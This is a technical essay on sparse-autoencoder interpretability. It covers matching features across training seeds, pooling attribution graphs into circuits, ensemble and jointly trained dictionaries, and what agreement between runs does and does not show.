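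TopK SAEs have the same problem at the boundary between the 32nd and 33rd largest scores, where a tiny change in score can add a feature and all its edges to the graph or remove them. Two runs with slightly different encoders will therefore often include different features. The selection is fragile even within one run. In Li's SAEs, removing a single upstream feature changed which downstream features were active in 92% of cases.

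To find the lost weight, Li added run B's inactive features back to the graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73% of the loss, which would bring the score to about 0.75. A random tenth recovered only 11%. The pair of runs with the same starting weights lost almost as much as the runs with separate seeds (0.34 compared with 0.38), so a shared initialisation does not prevent the problem.

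The features just below the cutoff, a tenth of the inactive ones, number about 1,635 per token and layer, compared with 32 active features. Including them all would multiply the number of possible edges by about 2,700, which is feasible for transferring graphs by computer but not for drawing a circuit. It makes more sense to keep these features while comparing runs and prune the pooled graph afterwards.

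The loss may be smaller for ReLU SAEs because their activations approach zero gradually, while a TopK feature drops straight from the cutoff value to zero. In a public pair of ReLU SAEs, features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the squared change in activations after a feature was removed, compared with 79% in Li's TopK SAEs. Li tested transfer between seeds only with TopK SAEs.

Pruning each run's graph before pooling adds a second cutoff. Suppose an edge has weight 0.11 in one run and 0.09 in another, and each graph keeps only edges of at least 0.10. The intersection of the pruned graphs omits the edge, and their average gives it a weight of 0.055. Averaging before pruning gives the correct 0.10.

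An intersection becomes stricter with each added run. If a real edge independently passes the cutoff in 80% of runs, it survives the intersection of five runs 33% of the time and of ten runs 11% of the time. A union becomes more permissive, and an accidental edge that appears in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of appearing in at least one of ten. Both problems can be avoided by reporting the fraction of runs that contain the edge, counting only runs that have both of the features it connects.

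Recovering more of the graph does not always improve the explanation of what the model does. Li compared the usual graph, which keeps the original selection of active features, with one that reapplies the TopK rule after predicting how the scores change. When Li removed one feature, the second graph predicted the next layer's activations much better, with a median relative error of 0.12 compared with 0.74. But when Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M, the second graph was worse at predicting changes in the model's preference for the correct verb form. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li tested only one task on one pair of SAEs, but the result is a reason to test a pooled circuit on outputs as well as on feature activations.

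Paths across several layers need a similar check. Multiplying the edges along a path counts only the effect that passes through the middle layer's features, so it misses any change in the part of the vector that the SAE does not reconstruct. When Li predicted activations two layers downstream this way, the median relative error was 0.88. Even with exact activations at the middle layer, the error was almost 1, no better than predicting no change. Taking the derivative through both blocks at once, without converting the middle vector into features, gave an error of 0.05. The strength of a pooled path should therefore be measured directly between its two ends, with the middle features used only to describe what lies between them.

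### Results that hold at a coarser level

Some results do not require individual features to correspond across runs. In the running example, if "animal" and "dog" are grouped together in each run, the group's attribution on the dog text is 2 + 1 = 3 in run A and 0 + 3 = 3 in run B. The runs agree without a sparse map or a reference run, but the total no longer shows how much "animal" and "dog" each contributed.

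Researchers already group features into "supernodes" to make large circuits readable. Cao and colleagues automate this grouping. They use the same distance between features as for matching, but join the model's internal states from all layers into one vector per token. They choose groups that keep the average distance between members small. To test the groups, they had a language model write a caption from half of a group's features, then pick out a remaining member from among features of other groups.

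| Accuracy over 200 circuits | Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 features in 5 groups, Cao and colleagues' distance | 60% | 69% |
| 50 features in 5 groups, decoder cosine | 52% | 69% |
| 200 features in 20 groups, Cao and colleagues' distance | 64% | 74% |
| 200 features in 20 groups, decoder cosine | 55% | 72% |

Their distance clearly helped on Gemma but made little difference on GPT-2. Even with the better method, a quarter to two fifths of the captions led to the wrong feature, so a supernode's name only roughly describes its members.

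Cao and colleagues also looked for groups of features that recur across circuits. They built many circuits for similar tasks, grouped the features in each into supernodes, and then clustered features by how often they shared a supernode. For circuits that continue a numbered sequence, this produced one group that detects opening brackets and another that detects repeated context.

All of these circuits used one fixed set of SAEs. The method should extend to several seeds, because the model's internal states don't depend on which SAE is trained, so features from every run could be clustered together. A supernode would then contain features from several runs, and a concept split into several features would add more members. Nobody has shown that such groups are stable across seeds. There also have to be enough groups for agreement between runs to be informative, since runs would agree on a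 single group containing every feature whenever they reconstruct the layer about equally well.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of a combined result that varies less than its parts. The method connects two features at successive SAE layers if they are active on the same inputs and their decoder directions are at least slightly aligned. It keeps the connections that are more common on prompts showing a target behaviour than on contrasting prompts. At each layer, it averages the decoder directions of the remaining features into one steering vector, which is added to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

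Saadatinia and colleagues built the circuits on Gemma-2-2B twice, each time from a different random sample of prompts. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets.

| | Toxic text | Agreeing with the user's stated views |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges (Jaccard) | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of features (Jaccard) | 0.86 | 0.62 |
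| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The edges varied most. Averaging explains part of the difference, because if two equal-sized sets of perpendicular directions share a fraction f of their members, the cosine between their averages is f. A Jaccard index of 0.86 corresponds to f = 0.93, so the steering vectors for toxic text were no more stable than expected from the feature overlap. For agreement with the user, 0.62 corresponds to f = 0.77, well below the observed cosine of 0.97. The features that differed between those samples must have had similar directions to the ones they replaced.

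Saadatinia and colleagues resampled prompts and kept the SAEs fixed, so their figures do not measure the effect of changing the SAE seed. The steering vectors were also less stable when they replaced the contrasting prompts with unrelated web text. The cosine with the original vector fell to 0.60 for toxic text and 0.35 for agreement with the user, and the new vector for agreement no longer reduced that behaviour.

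*PhysSAE* draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence allows. The researchers trained three SAEs on each of 18 networks that solve physics equations. The average cosine between matched features was only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. For each physical quantity, such as a gradient, they removed the feature that tracked it most closely and measured the smallest share of the domain that contained 80% of the effect. This share averaged 32%, compared with 59% for principal components, the directions along which data vary most. They conclude that this concentration is a stable property of the network even though the features are not.

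But the comparison varies the seed of the physics network, not of the SAE, and the published procedure measures concentration with only the first of the three SAEs. The paper reports a spread across network seeds below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but its results table lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33 and doesn't separate variation between seeds from variation between quantities. Repeating the measurement with the other two SAEs would directly test whether localised effects are stable when the features are not.

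### A procedure for pooling

The experiments above cover different parts of the problem. Li transfers graphs between SAE seeds but doesn't pool them into one circuit, the transcoder study compares seeds feature by feature, and Cao and colleagues group features without changing the SAEs. The procedure below combines these parts with the tests from earlier sections, but it has not been tested as a whole.

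1. Choose texts that pose one task in one format, and set some aside for matching. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so mixing them would add variation that has nothing to do with the SAEs.
2. Match the complete dictionaries at every layer before pruning any graph. Use decoder directions for the upstream end of an edge and encoder rows for the downstream end, and compare activations at both.
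3. Check a sample of matches by removing each feature and its partner separately. Li recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test beside how many have a high decoder cosine.
4. Pool the nodes. For each group of matched features, average the attributions over the runs that have a member, and give the number of runs.
5. Pool the edges between those groups, using each run's graph before it drops inactive features. Average the derivatives first, then apply the activations of the text and prune once.
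6. Calculate coverage for each run, and report the lowest value as well as the average.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled matches. Shuffling only among features with similar activation frequencies is a harder test, because frequent features can appear to agree by chance.

Coverage is the share of a run's attribution that the pooled result includes:

coverage = (summed absolute attribution of matched features) / (summed absolute attribution of all features and of the reconstruction error)

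Including the reconstruction error prevents a poor SAE from appearing well covered. Edges need a separate coverage figure, which will usually be lower because both ends must be matched. If 80% of the attribution at each end belongs to matched features and the ends are independent, only 64% of the edge weight is covered.

Reports of coverage should also state the matching rule, because coverage depends on it. On the dog text, the strict match gives 100% coverage, although the average is wrong. A layer-error tolerance of 0.25 rejects both relevant pairs, so coverage is 0%.

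The spread across runs should accompany every pooled number. If R runs all use the same T texts, the standard error of a pooled attribution is roughly

√(s²_run/R + s²_text/T)

where s_run is the standard deviation between runs and s_text is the standard deviation between texts. With s_run = 0.2, s_text = 1, four runs and 500 texts, this is 0.110. Doubling the number of texts reduces it only to 0.105, while doubling the number of runs reduces it to 0.084. More texts cannot compensate for having too few runs. Li's confidence intervals take both sources into account by leaving out one run and resampling the tokens each time.

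Circuits can vary widely with the texts used to find them, even without an SAE. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly resampled the data used to find circuits in ordinary language models. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard edge overlap of 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their edges. If two SAE seeds produce circuits with an overlap of 0.5, the seeds may account for only a small part of the disagreement. Rebuilding one run's circuit from resampled texts shows how much overlap to expect when the SAE stays the same.

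### Which claims a pooled result supports

The claims that a pooled analysis might make are listed here from the easiest to support to the hardest:

1. **This layer matters for the output.** A researcher can test this by changing the model's own vector at the layer. It does not depend on any SAE, so no features have to match.
2. **This group of features carries the effect.** The group's total attribution has to agree across runs and differ clearly from the totals of random groups of the same size. Splitting and absorption inside the group do no harm.
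3. **This concept contributes about this much.** Matched features have to agree in size as well as direction, on the texts in question. Coverage and the number of runs show how widely the result applies.
4. **This concept influences that one.** Both ends need matches, and the pooled edge should have the same sign in nearly every run. A direct intervention on the first feature should confirm the effect at the second layer.
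5. **This exact edge exists, with this weight.** The same two features have to recur, with the same encoder rows and decoder directions, and so does the weight between them. One-to-one matching reproduced only 22% of the squared weights between Li's seeds, so most individual edges are unlikely to meet this standard.

An edge that fails the last test may still be real within its own run. If removing feature 88 reliably lowers the activation of feature 19,530, the edge describes how the model behaves when measured with that run's dictionary. Another dictionary may divide the same influence among ten edges, in which case the explanation should specify which run it came from.

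## Pooling dictionaries or training them together instead of matching afterwards

Researchers can avoid matching finished runs by merging the features of several runs into one dictionary, or by changing the training so that different runs learn nearly the same dictionary. Both make attributions easier to combine, but the second also changes what agreement between runs means.

### Keeping every feature

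The simplest merged dictionary contains every feature from every run. Gadgil and colleagues prove that averaging the reconstructions of J SAEs is equivalent to concatenating their dictionaries and dividing every activation by J. They call this naive bagging. The merged dictionary has its own attributions, which can be computed without matching features across runs.

In the running example, bagging runs A and B halves every activation. On the dog text, A1 (animal) has an attribution of 1, A2 (dog) has 0.5 and B3 (dog and animal) has 1.5. These add up to the correct total of 3, and no number mixes two concepts. But finding how much "animal" contributed still requires matching B3 with A1 and A2, because B3 represents the same concepts as those two features.

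The near-copies also make interventions less effective. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier of professions by setting 20 gender-related features to zero. On their scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, eight bagged SAEs scored 0.021, while one larger SAE with the same total number of features scored 0.047. The ensemble probably scored lower because it held more than 20 similar gender features, so some remained active.

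Boosting reduces this duplication by training the SAEs in sequence. The first reconstructs x, each later one reconstructs the error left by those before it, and the final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs. Boosting scored 0.066 on the same task. However, the SAEs can't train in parallel, and each has a different target, so finding a feature only in the third SAE isn't evidence of whether it is stable.

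This table compares ensembles of eight SAEs with the larger SAE. GELU-1L is a language model with one layer.

| | Explained variance: larger SAE | Bagging | Boosting | Stability: larger SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

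To measure stability, Gadgil and colleagues trained each ensemble five times, took each feature's highest decoder cosine with any feature of the other four ensembles, and averaged these values. I would not read the high scores as agreement between runs. Bagging leaves every feature unchanged, yet the bagged ensemble scored higher than one of its members alone. The increase must come from searching more runs for a match. Each bagged feature is compared with features from 32 other runs (four ensembles of eight SAEs), while a feature of a single SAE, even a larger one, is compared with features from four. A feature that reappears in 5% of runs has an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 32 runs, but a 19% chance in four.

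### Keeping only the features that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues build a dictionary of ordinary size from the pooled features:

1. Remove near-duplicates (decoder cosine of at least 0.7) with the greedy procedure described earlier, taking the source runs in order.
2. Estimate the reappearance rate of each kept feature across the source runs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest rates.
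4. Train it on about 2 million more tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary run (89.2%). Its unstable share, which is 9.8% in an ordinary run, shrank as the researchers added source runs, and a modest number of runs gave most of the benefit. An SAE that started from the least recurrent features instead reconstructed worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. On other benchmarks, the recurrent dictionary performed about as well as an ordinary one. Its average interpretability score was higher (0.850 compared with 0.818), but it was slightly worse at removing unwanted information from a classifier (0.258 compared with 0.269).

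The extra training moves some features back towards instability. In one example, all the features that moved back had started with a reappearance rate of about 0.3 or more. The rates from step 2 therefore no longer describe the finished features, and anyone quoting reappearance rates has to measure them again, preferably against runs that did not contribute to the pool.

Step 1 can also discard features that aren't copies. If the procedure takes run A of the running example first, it keeps A's three features and drops all of B's, including B3, whose cosine with A1 is 0.71. If it takes run B first, and B3 precedes B2 in the numbering, it keeps only "Monday" and the direction of B3, so no combination of the kept directions can reproduce the cat text. In a real pool, other features or the extra training might fill such a gap.

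A merged dictionary conveniently gives one attribution per feature, but no estimate of how much that attribution would vary between runs. Estimating this variation requires building several merged dictionaries from separate sets of runs and then matching their features.

### Training several SAEs together

The alternative is to make the dictionaries agree during training. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs in parallel and added a penalty to the loss:

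α × average over pairs of SAEs of (1 − mean maximum cosine)

The penalty, weighted by α, is zero when every feature has an identical counterpart in the other SAEs. Any SAE that began with too many inactive features was restarted.

Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs this way on GPT-2, with between 6 and 30 active features per token. The method lowered reconstruction error by 17.5% for the sparsest SAE and raised it by 8.6% for the least sparse. They report these changes as 21% and 8% because they divide by the new error instead of the old one. They do not give a figure for how much more similar the GPT-2 dictionaries became.

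With a shared code, several decoders use the same activations z, so feature 12 is active on the same inputs in all of them and no matching is needed. At a single layer, though, this achieves little, because decoders that reconstruct the same x from the same z should all end up the same. For given activations, finding the decoder with the lowest squared error is a linear regression, and the solution is unique unless some features' activations are exact linear combinations of the others'. Shared codes make more sense between two layers or two models, where each decoder reconstructs something different.

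### Making separate runs more reproducible

Other methods keep the runs separate but change the training setup that every run uses. The studies use different models, baselines and measures of agreement, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a small L2 penalty on the weights to the loss. Because every decoder direction has a fixed length of one, the penalty effectively shrinks only the encoder. With the penalty, the share of live features that met the strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35% in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M.

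About 90% of the features collapsed in the process, and with 40 active features per token only 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller change than the one in percentages. The researchers suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. The regularised SAEs often did well on a set of benchmarks that includes how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions. However, 115 of 300 sampled from the remaining features received no valid explanation, whereas all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE received one.

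Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each feature's encoder row and decoder direction to have a dot product of exactly 1. Adding one unit of the direction to x then raises the feature's own score by one. They train a free vector aⱼ and compute the encoder row from it:

Eⱼ = aⱼ + ((1 − aⱼ · dⱼ) / ‖dⱼ‖²) dⱼ

In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, decoder directions were closer across seeds than with standard training, starting early in training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this but give no numbers. Reconstruction also improved, and in small ReLU SAEs the share of dead features fell from about 20% to nearly zero. Having fewer dead features would by itself raise the average similarity between runs, so it may explain part of the gain in agreement.

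The constraint does not prevent absorption. In the running example, the dot product is 1 for all of run A's features, for B2, where g · (g − s) = 1, and for B3, where √2·s · (g + s)/√2 = 1. Both dictionaries satisfy the constraint perfectly, so it does not favor either.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, target absorption and splitting directly. For each feature i, they find the feature j of the same dictionary with the closest decoder direction, and penalise

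(decoder cosine)² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the feature's summed squared activations over a batch. (A negative cosine counts as zero.) Suppose one concept has strength 3 on one input and 4 on another. If two features take one input each, the norms add up to 3 + 4 = 7. If one feature takes both, its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The usual sparsity penalty, which sums activations, is 7 in both cases. In the running example, run A's directions are perpendicular and its penalty is zero, while B2 and B3 have a cosine of 0.71 and are penalised. This method therefore does favour run A.

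On Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five seeds, the measured absorption rate fell from 0.191 to 0.066, and the score for preserving the model's predictions stayed at 0.96. The "consistency" in the method's full name refers to inputs within one run, and Jin and colleagues did not compare the dictionaries from their five seeds. Less absorption should make one-to-one matching more accurate, but we don't yet know whether it makes runs agree more.

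Choi and colleagues do without an encoder throughout training, not just afterwards. For each input, an iterative solver looks for the sparse activations that best reconstruct it with the current directions, then refits the sizes of the nonzero ones without the sparsity penalty. The loss also penalizes similar directions in features that are active together. Across two vision models and two language models, matched features had an average decoder cosine of 0.84 and an average activation correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the averages of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of the six on each measure. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs, but the method took more computation.

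Removing the encoder complicates circuits, because the attribution graph W = EJD needs encoder rows. A substitute exists. Let D_S contain the directions of the features that are active at a token. As long as a small change in x doesn't alter which features are active, the best-fitting activations are

z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ(x − b)

and the matrix in front of (x − b) can take the place of E. But it depends on the whole set of active features, so it changes from token to token, and a pooled edge would have to average over those changes too.

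### Whether trained agreement is evidence

The main objection to these methods is that agreement produced by training is no longer evidence that the model contains the feature. Suppose features for real concepts appear in 80% of ordinary runs and accidental features in 20%. Finding a feature in one run then favours a real concept by 4 to 1, and finding it in two independent runs does so by 16 to 1 (0.64 against 0.04). If a penalty makes the second run copy every feature of the first, the feature is certain to appear again, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1.

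Partial dependence between runs has a similar effect. If a feature's presence in one run has correlation c with its presence in another, R runs provide about as much information on how often the feature appears as R/(1 + (R − 1)c) independent runs. With c = 0.5, ten runs provide about as much information as 1.8 independent runs.

Marks and colleagues justify their penalty with an experiment on synthetic data. In two SAEs trained without it, features that were more similar across the SAEs were also more similar to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.63. This supports using agreement as evidence when training doesn't force it. Still, about 15 of the 512 features in one of these SAEs could agree closely with the other SAE and match no true direction. The full method removed these features and recovered more of the true directions, so forcing agreement can improve a dictionary. But the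 researchers could confirm the improvement because they knew the true directions, which are unknown for a language model.

The objection applies less directly to methods that keep runs separate. In aligned training, no information passes between two seeds, so if both learn a feature, the seed did not determine it, though the shared training recipe might have. When several dictionaries reconstruct the layer equally well, a constraint can make every run converge on the same one. The agreement then shows that the recipe is reproducible, but not that anything in the model singles out that dictionary. The extreme case is the archetypal SAEs that agreed because they started with the same decoder.

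Agreement can also rise because a dictionary gets worse. Without the term that keeps active features apart, Choi and colleagues' method reached an average matched cosine of 0.85 on CLIP, an image model, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But 5,564 of the 12,288 features learned without the term were near-duplicates, compared with one for the full method. Removing the duplicates lowered the 0.85 score. Across their synthetic data sets, agreement between seeds correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions (0.90), though they caution that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery.

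A useful control is to apply the new recipe to a copy of the language model with random weights. If it produces as much agreement there as on the trained model, the agreement comes from the recipe.

### When a stable vocabulary is enough

The reply to the objection is that a stable vocabulary is useful even if it is one choice among several. Maps likewise need an agreed line of zero longitude, even though the line could have run through another city. If every analysis uses the same dictionary, researchers can compare texts and check each other's results without matching features first.

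I think this is a good reply for claims that specify which dictionary they are about. The claim "Over these 500 texts, feature 88 of this dictionary contributed 0.7 on average" doesn't need a second run. The claim that removing the feature's contribution lowers the output doesn't need one either, because an intervention tests the model itself, however the direction was found. The reply also works for claims about the total effect of a group of features, as long as interventions confirm the effect and the result specifies which dictionary defined the group.

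It does not support the claim that the model represents "animal" and "dog" separately, or that a particular edge exists independently of the dictionary, because another equally accurate dictionary might combine the two features. It also doesn't justify treating jointly trained runs as repeated measurements. In the earlier example with four runs and 500 texts, the standard error of a pooled attribution was 0.110. If a penalty removed all variation between the runs, the same formula would give 0.045, even though the runs would provide no more information about the model.

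A researcher who needs both a stable dictionary and evidence of which features recur across runs can train the dictionary by any of these methods and keep several ordinary runs, each with its own seed, out of that process. How often a dictionary feature reappears in those runs is still informative, because they were trained independently of it. Each run must still be matched, but only to one fixed dictionary.
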